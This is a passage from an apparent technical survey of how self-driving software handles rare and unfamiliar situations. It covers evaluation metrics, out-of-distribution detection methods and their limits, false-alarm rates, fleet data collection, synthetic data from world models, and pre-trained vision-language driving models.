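The three models with the highest NAVSIM scores have the three lowest averages in AlpaSim. This comparison favours the two models that trained in the simulator, since the others were also tested on unfamiliar images. Even so, the NAVSIM scores did not predict the difference. Open-loop scores are more reliable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures decreased together within one family of models, but this relationship did not hold between families.

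The distance between a single plan and the recorded path can also fail to show that the plan is dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a method called FluidTest and apply it to 151 scenes from Waymo's collection of unusual situations. Annotators compared each planned path with the expert's and judged whether the difference added a threat, such as a collision risk or a failure to yield. An AI system then sorted the threats into 32 types, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

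| Planner | Average distance from the expert's path | Plans with an added threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

The planner closest to the expert's path added threats most often. The planners' distances from that path were nearly equal, though, so this is better evidence that distance cannot distinguish these planners than that a smaller distance is worse. Within one planner, larger distances tended to go with more threats. Human raters' scores were no better a guide, since 40% of the plans in the highest-scoring group still added a threat.

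The annotators had instructions to flag every plausible danger, so these percentages are not crash rates. Three of the project's researchers agreed on 79% of scenes, while outside annotators were less consistent. FluidTest also evaluates one plan from one moment, so it does not measure how errors compound. Testing these scenes in closed loop would require accurately reconstructing each one, which Sun and colleagues consider difficult where the road layout is complex, the light is poor or objects are hidden.

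## Whether the software can recognise an unfamiliar situation

If driving software could detect when its input was unlike its training data, it could slow the car or ask for help, even if it had not been trained to handle the situation. The software's own confidence score is least reliable on such input, although it is the obvious signal to use.

### Why confidence scores mislead

A classifier computes a score for each class it knows, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If f₁ to f_K are the scores for K classes, the probability of class k is

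p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose a detector has classes only for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and it gives a loose horse scores of 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The formula converts these scores to probabilities of 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. Scores of −9, −8 and −5 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The formula divides all the probability among the known classes, so 93.6% means only that the horse looks more like a pedestrian than like a car or a cyclist.

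Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network's confidence can increase as inputs move further from the training data. ReLU networks, a very common type, compute functions made of many linear pieces. If we multiply an input by a growing number α, it eventually enters a piece that extends to infinity and stays there. Within that piece, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing. For example, with two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

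The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. But experiments show a milder form of the same problem. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network's average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

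Training the network to give every class the same probability on images of random noise then reduced the share of house numbers accepted to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. The share stayed at 71% for photographs in the same style as the familiar images but of other kinds of object. Unfamiliar objects on a road are more like these photographs, since they appear in ordinary street scenes through the usual camera.

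Calibrating a model's confidence scores does not enable it to recognise an unfamiliar situation. When a calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right in 90 of 100 cases. But developers adjust the scores on a validation set of familiar input, and the match between confidence and accuracy breaks down on unfamiliar input, as Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*.

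### The reject option

With a reject option, a model gives no answer when its confidence is too low. This usually happens when an input lies close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this works where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary then runs through the region where the classes overlap. In a region without examples, the boundary's position depends only on the model's inductive bias, so distance from it is a poor guide to whether the classification is reliable. The loose horse may lie far from the boundary between pedestrians and cyclists, in which case the model will still classify it as one or the other.

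Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, regardless of the model's confidence, but there is seldom time for that in a moving car.

In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) improved the trigger by training a second network to estimate the probability that the first one gives to the correct class. This estimate identified the first network's mistakes better than that network's own confidence did, on both single-object photographs and street scenes. But the second network also learns from labelled, familiar images, and Corbière developed a separate measure for unfamiliar ones.

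### Disagreement between networks

Several methods compare the predictions of many possible models. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and averages the predictions of all possible sets, with those that fit the data better counting for more. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible, so Monte Carlo dropout approximates it by running the same image through a network several times, each time with different parts switched off at random. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting points.

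Suppose three networks give probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5% that a shape is a pedestrian. Their average is 50%, the same as if all three had given 50%. The wide spread in the first case suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer, whereas three outputs of 50% suggest that the image itself is ambiguous.

Arnez and colleagues found that ensembles tend to give better predictions and better uncertainty estimates than dropout. But the computation and memory an ensemble needs grow in proportion to the number of networks in it, which is a serious drawback in a car.

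The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if they have all learned to recognise road workers by their high-visibility vests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither ensembles nor larger models remove the underlying problem, which is that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class to choose, while a detector needs to establish whether the input belongs to any of them. A distant shape that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist produces high uncertainty even if the training data contain thousands like it.

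Manchingal and colleagues report that models which output sets of probabilities separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than ensembles and Bayesian networks do. Their results come from general photo collections such as CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence about driving.

### Distance and reconstruction

Another family of methods ignores the final probabilities and uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before choosing a class. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the features z of a new image are from the nearest class:

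distance² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the class average. If the feature averages 10 for pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 2, an input with the value 16 is three standard deviations away.

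Detecting unfamiliar images from a network's features fails if the network has not learned the features that matter. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the method could detect dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537 on AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, while guessing scores 0.5. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A perception network trained only to find people and signs may likewise not learn features that show whether a sign's pole is fixed in the ground.

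Irrelevant features also add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of larger networks rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and combinations that suited one set of these images made detection worse on others.

Reconstruction methods use a generative model to redraw the camera image, or only the road surface, and flag places where the result differs from the original. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports that these methods tend to need too much computation for real-time use. They also rely on unfamiliar content being harder to redraw, so they miss an object that the model redraws well and may flag an ordinary puddle that it redraws badly. Generative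 models that estimate how probable an image is have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues cite studies in which such models assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Comparing recent input with the training data

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed monitoring a batch of recent inputs instead of judging each one separately. One of their measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

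D = max over x of |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

F(x) is the share of values that are no larger than x. If 10% of training images but 60% of recent images fall below a certain brightness, the distance D is at least 0.5. The car continues as normal when the distance is small, but when it is large, the system stops relying on the classifier and might, for example, prompt the driver to take over.

The developer has to choose the threshold and the batch size. For a synthetic driving example, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues calculated in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) that a reliable comparison needed about 140 samples, while an earlier method had given 120. At ten samples a second, collecting 140 takes 14 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 194 metres. Farhad and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous estimate of uncertainty, so a developer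 could set a stricter limit near a school.

Batch comparison suits lasting changes such as fog, a new region or a dirty camera, but not a single strange object, because one frame in 140 can change either share by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction can be added to any classifier and outputs a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the correct class 90% of the time and has 99 labelled calibration images. For each image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class. The 90th smallest of these 99 values becomes the cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every class for which 1 minus its probability is at most the cut-off.

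The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off.

A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If 10% of the calibration images come from night driving, the prediction sets might contain the correct class for 95% of day images and 45% of night images, which averages 90%. If 40% of the driving in service is at night, they would contain it only 75% of the time. And if the object belongs to none of the known classes, no set can contain the correct answer. Manchingal and colleagues therefore regard conformal prediction as mainly a measure of chance variation, not of missing knowledge.

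### Scores on unexpected obstacles

Researchers test detectors on photographs of roads with unexpected objects, such as animals, rocks or lost cargo. The detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the benchmark compares these scores with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The main benchmarks use two measures:

- Average precision summarises how many of the flagged pixels really belong to an unexpected object, as the threshold is lowered to find more of them. A perfect detector scores 100%.
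- The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Lower is better.

The table shows the best results from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). The comparison includes the paper's own method, also called LARAD.

| Benchmark | Highest average precision | Lowest false-positive rate at 95% detection |
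|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, varied objects | 96.6% (LARAD) | 1.98% (UNO) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | 95.3% (MultiShiftSeg) | 0.05% (OoDDINO) |
| RoadAnomaly | 96.4% (PixOOD) | 3.96% (LARAD) |
| Fishyscapes, objects added digitally | 98.0% (LARAD) | 0.04% (LARAD) |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 93.6% (PixOOD) | 0.54% (PixOOD) |

Progress has been fast. On the varied objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, a method from 2022 had an average precision of 49% and wrongly flagged 41% of ordinary pixels.

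But no method performs best on every benchmark. PixOOD is the best on Lost and Found, yet its average precision on SegmentMeIfYouCan's varied objects is only 69%, and it flags 54% of ordinary pixels there. LARAD does well on those objects but reaches only 78% on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. A detector chosen for its score on one benchmark could therefore perform much worse on another.

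Even a low false-alarm rate per pixel can mean many false alarms, since 2% of a 1280 by 720 image is about 18,000 pixels. The benchmarks are also small. The sets that Yan and Elger describe contain between 10 and 327 images, and they concentrate on scenes with something unexpected in them, whereas nearly every image from a real road is ordinary.

### False alarms when novelty is rare

Suppose a monitor checks the scene ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary checks. In 1,000 hours of driving it makes 36 million checks and raises about 360,000 false alarms, an average of one every ten seconds. If the car meets one dangerous unfamiliar situation in that time, and the monitor detects it in all 30 checks while it is visible, fewer than one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. Reducing false alarms to one every 100 hours would require a false alarm rate of one in 3.6 million checks.

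Consecutive frames are nearly identical, however, so false alarms come in runs. If a misleading shadow or reflection typically triggers alarms in 20 frames in a row, the 360,000 alarms amount to 18,000 separate episodes, or one every 200 seconds. That is less disruptive, but still far too frequent if the car brakes each time.

The simplest filter ignores an alarm unless it persists for, say, five frames. This would remove almost all false alarms if errors in different frames were independent, because the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if each false alarm has a 95% chance of continuing into the next frame, which gives the average run of 20 frames, then 0.95⁴ or about 81% of them last long enough to pass the filter. The car would still have a false alarm about every four minutes. The filter would also delay a genuine alarm by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at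 130 km/h travels 14 metres.

Other filters use new information, such as whether an object is in the car's path or whether a second sensor confirms that something solid is there. If a lidar check wrongly confirmed only 1% of the camera's remaining 14,700 false episodes, about 150 would be left, or one every seven hours. The lidar check works only if the two sensors make different mistakes, and it cannot confirm that a sign or gesture has an unfamiliar meaning.

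The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how the car responds to them. Lifting off the accelerator every four minutes might annoy passengers, but stopping on a motorway that often would be dangerous. Most benchmarks score single images and cannot measure any of this, though Yan and Elger mention a newer video data set that also scores delay and consistency over time.

### What no detector can guarantee

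In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when a method can learn to detect unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. To count as learning, the method must come close to the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar input is and however often it occurs.

They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same input. Koopman's two street scenes produce the same image when a parked car hides the base of the pole. Suppose the training data contain only ordinary stop signs. A detector that accepts the image as familiar misses every road worker, while one that flags it as unfamiliar also wrongly flags every ordinary sign. The better choice depends on how common road workers are, and the training data contain no information about that.

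Fang and colleagues also prove a negative result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar situations never produce the same input. The result applies to models of limited complexity, including standard neural networks, when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap may be a new kind of situation or an ordinary one missing from the sample.

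*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that removing the limit on complexity does not help, but that detection becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar input. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

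If familiar inputs fill the whole range from 0 to 1 on each of ten features, and an input counts as unfamiliar when it is at least 0.1 from every example, covering them all takes billions of examples. With fewer, the software would raise alarms about ordinary situations that the sample missed. These alarms would keep occurring because traffic has a heavy tail, meaning many situations that are each rare but together common.

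Under these theorems, a detector may still recognise a particular obstacle as unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable conditions may explain the good benchmark results. A sofa on a motorway may meet these conditions, but a damp road, which lies between the dry and wet roads in the training data, probably does not. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different settings rather than one for all of them.

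### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors look for unusual textures, so they miss objects that are hazardous only because of where they are. A traffic cone, for example, is harmless at the roadside but has the same texture when it is in the lane. The usual training method makes this worse because developers paste objects from other photo collections into street scenes, and a model can succeed by recognising that the pasted object looks different from its surroundings.

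To train LARAD, Mu and colleagues instead moved objects from the background of street photographs onto the road. People then removed implausible results, such as floating objects, which left more than 6,000 training images. The network also compares each part of the image with its surroundings. LARAD's benchmark scores combine misplaced familiar objects with exotic ones, so they do not show how much better it is at finding the misplaced ones. Its training also covers only one type of unusual arrangement, which does not include, for example, a road worker holding a stop sign while standing in a normal place.

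Models trained on images and text offer broader knowledge of what belongs on a road. Yan and Elger use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Their method first finds gaps in the area the software identified as road. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of 19 ordinary classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If a description matches with more than 80% confidence, the method treats the object as familiar, and otherwise as an anomaly.

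This removes false alarms caused by ordinary cars and pedestrians, but it could also remove correct alarms. For example, the method may dismiss a road sign lying in the lane because it closely matches the description of a traffic sign.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) applies the same kind of knowledge inside the detector, by aligning its image features with text. On Lost and Found, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, from 46.0% to 69.5%. PixOOD scores much higher without such alignment. The test measures how well a detector finds unexpected obstacles, so it is only indirect evidence about unusual combinations.

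A more direct approach is to give a language model a written list of the objects in the scene and their positions, and ask whether anything about the arrangement is odd. It might flag a lorry carrying traffic lights, even though the perception software has identified both the lorry and the lights correctly. Such models are too slow to check every frame. A faster detector could select scenes for them, but they would not receive any unusual scene that the detector missed.

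The list must also include the relevant detail. A language model, like the planner in a modular system, cannot distinguish Koopman's two scenes if the list contains only a person and a stop sign.

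## Collecting and simulating the missing cases

Even if a car can recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, its developer still has to add examples of that situation to the training data, either from the road or from a simulator, to train the car to drive through it.

### The fleet data cycle

Cars record far more than a company can store or label, so onboard software saves a clip only after certain events, such as a driver taking over, hard braking, or a detector finding a chosen kind of object. In shadow mode, the driving software plans a path while a person drives, and the car saves the clip if the plan differs from what the person does. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) lists shadow mode, instrumented fleets, roadside sensors and vehicles owned by the public as sources of real data, but notes that collection is costly and captures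 rare events only by chance.

Engineers also search recordings they already have. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a tool that finds clips by caption, visual similarity, detected objects or the car's path. Nvidia used it to find construction zones, rare weather and complicated interactions, gave those clips extra weight in training, and built separate test sets for such conditions.

People or labelling software then add the correct answers, and the developer retrains the model. Before release, the new version must pass regression tests, which repeat past failures and ordinary scenes to check that nothing has got worse. These tests can miss new faults. If the retrained model fails once in 200 encounters with a certain type of junction, and the tests include 20 such encounters, it has a 90% chance of passing them all. A fix may also be too narrow, as when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped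 school buses after software updates meant to prevent it.

Triggers mainly find variants of failures that engineers already know about. Engineers who search for hand-held stop signs must already suspect that these signs cause trouble, and they need examples to train a classifier to detect them. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous scenes that resemble known failures and 1,000 that do not, and its triggers catch 80% of the first group and 5% of the second. Then 800 of the 850 saved clips, or 94%, show variants of known failures.

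Hard braking and disagreement with a driver are more general triggers, but they also miss cases. If a car pulls away too early from a road worker's sign and nothing is coming the other way, nobody brakes, so the braking trigger doesn't detect the mistake. Disagreement with a driver can't be used as a trigger in a driverless car.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Even after a successful search, rare clips make up a tiny share of the training data. A developer can show them to the model more often, which is called resampling, or give them more weight during training, as in importance weighting. Used this way, both methods deliberately depart from the real frequencies, which can make the model worse at common cases.

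*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on recordings of pedestrians. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's recorded movement and predicted several possible paths for the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the distance between the person's real final position and the closest prediction. The hardest cases are those on which an older model made the largest errors.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | All but the hardest 5% | All cases |
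|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 m | 0.26 m | 0.32 m |
| Resampling | 2.17 m | 0.41 m | 0.47 m |
| Reweighting | 2.47 m | 0.26 m | 0.32 m |
| SAIL | 1.69 m | 0.25 m | 0.27 m |

Resampling reduced the error on the hardest cases by 15% but raised it on common ones by 58%. Reweighting changed little. SAIL groups similar paths during training and gives more weight to those that the network is worst at recognising as members of their group. It also uses a different network from the methods in the other three rows, so its advantage does not come from the weighting alone.

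On vehicles in the nuScenes data, SAIL's final error on the hardest 1% was 1.58 metres after two seconds, compared with 2.22 metres for the next-best method. It was slightly less accurate on common cases, with an average error along the path of 0.16 metres, against 0.14 for the best earlier method.

The advantage was smaller when Rao and colleagues ranked each model's results by its own errors. At six seconds, SAIL's final error on its own worst 1% of cases was 17.2 metres, 8.4% below the best competitor's. This test used a longer forecast and different competitors, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Still, choosing the hard cases by an old model's errors probably makes newer models look better than they are, because they have different weaknesses.

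The cases a model predicts worst may also not be the dangerous ones. Rao and colleagues listed the 5% of nuScenes cases with the largest prediction errors and the 5% with the highest collision risk, judged by how soon two road users would collide if they kept their speed and direction. Fewer than 3% of the cases on one list were also on the other, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A developer who gives extra weight only to the model's largest errors could therefore miss most of the dangerous cases.

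### Whether more data helps with rare cases

A company can also collect more driving of every kind and train larger models on it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied this at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, to predict the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds. With the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss followed

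L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computation does not lower. The best use of ten times as much computation was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The floor could be the true unpredictability of traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect limits of their study, such as the size of the data set, overlapping examples and a basic description of each scene.

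The researchers then adapted the models to drive in a simulator. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computation increased. They had chosen varied and interesting test scenarios, so the gains were not confined to uneventful driving.

However, Baniodeh and colleagues broke down the prediction results by type of road user and not by rarity, and an average can improve without any improvement in rare cases. Suppose one example in 10,000 is dangerous and has 20 times the usual loss. Dangerous examples then contribute only 0.2% of the total loss, so the average could fall by 10% even if the model learned nothing about those examples. They also note that "less interesting modes, like driving straight" dominate the training data.

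On nuScenes, models with the same average error can also differ in their worst cases. SAIL and an older model, LAformer, both have an average final error of 2.42 metres, but on the 1% of cases where each does worst, SAIL's error is 17.2 metres and LAformer's is 19.0 metres. Models with lower averages still tend to do better on hard cases.

Recordings of other road users are a cheap way to get more data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that training a model on ten miles of others' driving improved it about as much as training on two to three miles of its own car's driving. A fleet operator can so use rare manoeuvres that happen near its cars as training data, although all the observations in this study came from Waymo's own sensors.

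### Edited recordings and adversarial search

A developer can create a synthetic case by changing one thing in a real recording. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) gives the example of making an ordinary car in a recorded scene overtake and stop. The model in Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) can regenerate a selected part of a video without changing the rest.

*ECoSim* (2026) moves rare behaviour from one scene to another. It starts with the 0.1% of recorded scenarios that a traffic model predicts least accurately, including aggressive U-turns and drivers threading between stopped cars. Moving the behaviour to a scene that suits it leads to fewer collisions than moving it to a random one.

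Editing becomes harder if the simulated car leaves the recorded route. The cameras never captured the view from its new position, so a scene reconstructed from their images may be blurred, have missing parts or show ghost objects.

Adversarial search looks for traffic that the driving model handles badly. VILTA, the training method from Chen and colleagues, selects the vehicle closest to the car and looks up a dangerous manoeuvre that fits that vehicle's position. For example, an oncoming vehicle may cross into the car's lane or make a U-turn. A vision-language model then edits the vehicle's expected path to include the manoeuvre. Further steps smooth the path and make it physically possible to drive. Training alternates between edited and normal traffic.

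VILTA's list has six manoeuvres, all by other vehicles, so it would not produce a road worker with a stop sign. A longer list would help only if it included situations the model cannot handle. *SPHINX* (2026) argues that scenarios should target the reasons a particular model fails, because variety alone does not make them useful for training. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) keeps all the real data and uses the model's driving score in simulation to choose a fixed number of synthetic scenes to add.

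### World models

A generative world model creates new sensor recordings of driving. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents one that has simulated a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which gives engineers more control over the appearance of each object.

| World model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
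| Waymo | Driving actions, road layout and traffic, written instructions, or dashcam video | Camera images and lidar |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | A first image, a written description, a map with boxes for road users, and earlier frames | Video from one or more cameras |
| Cheng and colleagues | A written description, camera positions, the car's path, a map, and a box, picture and description for each object | Video from several cameras and lidar |

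OmniDreams works in a loop with a driving model and a conventional simulator. The driving model chooses an action, the simulator moves the car and the other road users, and OmniDreams draws the next few frames for the driving model. OmniDreams therefore controls how the scene looks, while the simulator largely controls what the vehicles do.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. In 20-second runs of OmniDreams, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, because each new frame builds on the flaws of earlier ones. Nvidia also runs ordinary detectors on the generated video to check that they find the requested vehicles and lane lines.

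A generated video can look real without showing what the engineer asked for, so Cheng and colleagues use a vision-language model to check whether each generated object matches its reference picture. The objects matched in 62.7% of checks, compared with 13.4% for an earlier world model. Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurements of realism.

The most relevant test of synthetic training data is whether a model trained on it works on real scenes. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* trained two object detectors, DETR3D and PETR, and measured their mean average precision on real recordings from one target region. Some of the synthetic scenes came from a digital twin, a simulated copy of that region.

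| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real, from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic, without the digital twin | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Synthetic, with the digital twin | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from elsewhere, plus both kinds of synthetic data | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Training on synthetic scenes from the target location worked better than training on real scenes from elsewhere for DETR3D, but slightly worse for PETR. Combining the two kinds of scenes gave the best results for both detectors, though some of that gain may come from the larger amount of training data.

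### Gaps in the generator

The main objection to synthetic cases is that a generator also learns from recordings, so it can have the same gaps as the driving model. Cheng and colleagues found that many of the rare objects they wanted appeared in fewer than five of their clips, and after general training the world model could not draw such objects reliably. OmniDreams had trouble with unusual objects that engineers pasted into the first image. The simulator's map had no box for these objects, so it conflicted with the image, which led to visual errors and inconsistent motion. Nvidia retrained a version with some boxes randomly removed, so that it also learned to infer movement from the images.

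Recordings of careful drivers also contain few swerves and almost no crashes. A generator trained on them therefore has little data on what happens after a bad decision, and a driving model needs that information most to learn from its mistakes.

Synthetic events can also occur at the wrong frequency. Suppose a parked car pulls out in one of every 1,000 real encounters but in one of every ten synthetic ones. A model trained mainly on the synthetic scenes will overestimate the probability of this a hundredfold, and may brake for every parked car. Importance weighting could correct the imbalance, but only if the developer knows the real frequency, and developers rarely know it for uncommon events. The same problem affects crash rates estimated by simulation.

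The simulated physics can also be wrong. If simulated cars stop as quickly on a wet road as on a dry one, a driving model may learn to leave too little distance. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that searching for dangerous scenes can produce implausible ones, because the search optimises a proxy for danger. Training on these scenes may improve results in simulation without reducing risk on the road. There are still no standard tests for the coverage, realism and safety benefit of synthetic rare cases.

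One reply is to train the generator on much more than driving. Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so it can show things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. This works well for gaps in appearance but less well for lidar and behaviour. General videos show what an elephant looks like, but not what Waymo's lidar would measure, and few real measurements exist to compare with the generated ones.

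Even if a generator has broader knowledge, engineers must still think of a rare case, such as an elephant, before they can request it. If they don't specify a scene, the generator will tend to produce common scenes more often than rare ones.

Simulations can also start from recordings of real events. Waymo can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own cameras and lidar would record, and says this gives the most realistic results because the scene comes from actual footage. Cheng and colleagues adapt their world model to each rare case with a few real clips, mixed in equal parts with ordinary driving so that the model can still simulate common scenes. Both approaches require a recording of the event, but it can come from outside the company's fleet.

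### Training with and without synthetic cases

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on trucks carrying trees. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of these trucks. Adding 500 synthetic clips raised this to 69.7%, while the detector's average precision on the regular test set hardly changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. This is strong evidence that a small number of synthetic examples can fill a known gap in perception. But the detector still missed about three in ten of the trucks, and the experiment did not test how a car would drive near these trucks.

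In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that takes a real front-camera video of a rare event and creates the missing side views, so that dashcam recordings can train a model that needs several cameras. They gave the Alpamayo R1 driving model different kinds of extra training, then tested it in simulated work zones, complex intersections and encounters with cyclists and uncommon vehicles.

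| Extra training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random real clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare events, all views real | 0.764 | 0% |
| Rare events, side views generated | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Training on random clips accounts for most of the improvement, so comparing only with the untrained model would have greatly exaggerated the value of rare events. Generated side views worked almost as well as real ones, but the events themselves were real. The result is therefore stronger evidence for adding generated views to real recordings than for simulating new situations.

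The differences among the trained models are also based on very few collisions. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the collision rates in the table seem to be calculated from 17 or 18 events, in which case 11.1% would be only two collisions. Even with 53 independent events, a model with a true collision rate of 5% would have about a 7% chance of having no collisions.

Adding the Waymo clips improved the driving score for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but lowered it at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Waymo clips having too few intersections where people or traffic cones directed the cars, which were the main kind in the original set of rare events.

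## Whether large pre-trained models can handle unseen situations

Engineers can deliberately record or simulate a rare case only if they have thought of it. Large pre-trained models might help with cases they haven't thought of, because these models learn from text and images about much more than driving. A fleet's recordings may contain no overturned lorry, flooded street or police officer waving cars through a red light, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of all three. A model trained on this material might already be able to interpret such scenes, and need driving data only to learn how to plan a path from that interpretation.

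Waymo expects Gemini's general knowledge to help its driving model understand rare and novel scenes. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports Nvidia's view that cars need to reason about cause and effect when situations "fall outside a model's training experience". These approaches could work in principle. Zhao proves that driving records alone cannot distinguish an unfamiliar plastic bag from a block of concrete, but the proof does not rule out doing so with additional information, and pre-training is one source of it.

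### An adviser or a single model

One design uses a slow pre-trained model to guide a fast planner. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model in the cloud receives images from eight cameras and writes a description of the hazards, a risk level and a short driving instruction. A small planner combines this output with the camera images and the car's recent motion. It gives the instruction a weight of only 0.3, so that a mistaken instruction cannot easily dominate. Waymo's fleet also pairs a fast component with a slower vision-language model.

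The other design is a vision-language-action model, a single model that takes in images and text and outputs a path, often with written reasoning. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's EMMA, which is based on Gemini. It receives camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs future positions. Understanding AI describes EMMA as a research prototype that was not ready for commercial use. Waymo kept refining the approach, which led to the system now in its cars.

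In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model writes an explanation of what the car should do and why. A separate component, the action expert, then generates the path from the images, the instruction and the explanation. According to Nvidia, the current Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters for reasoning and 2 billion for the action expert. On 1,434 difficult recordings, the best of its six proposed paths was on average 0.91 metres from the real one over 6.4 seconds, but a car has to choose one path in advance. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, Nvidia intends the models mainly to train smaller ones that can run in a vehicle.

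### Scores on Waymo's rare scenarios

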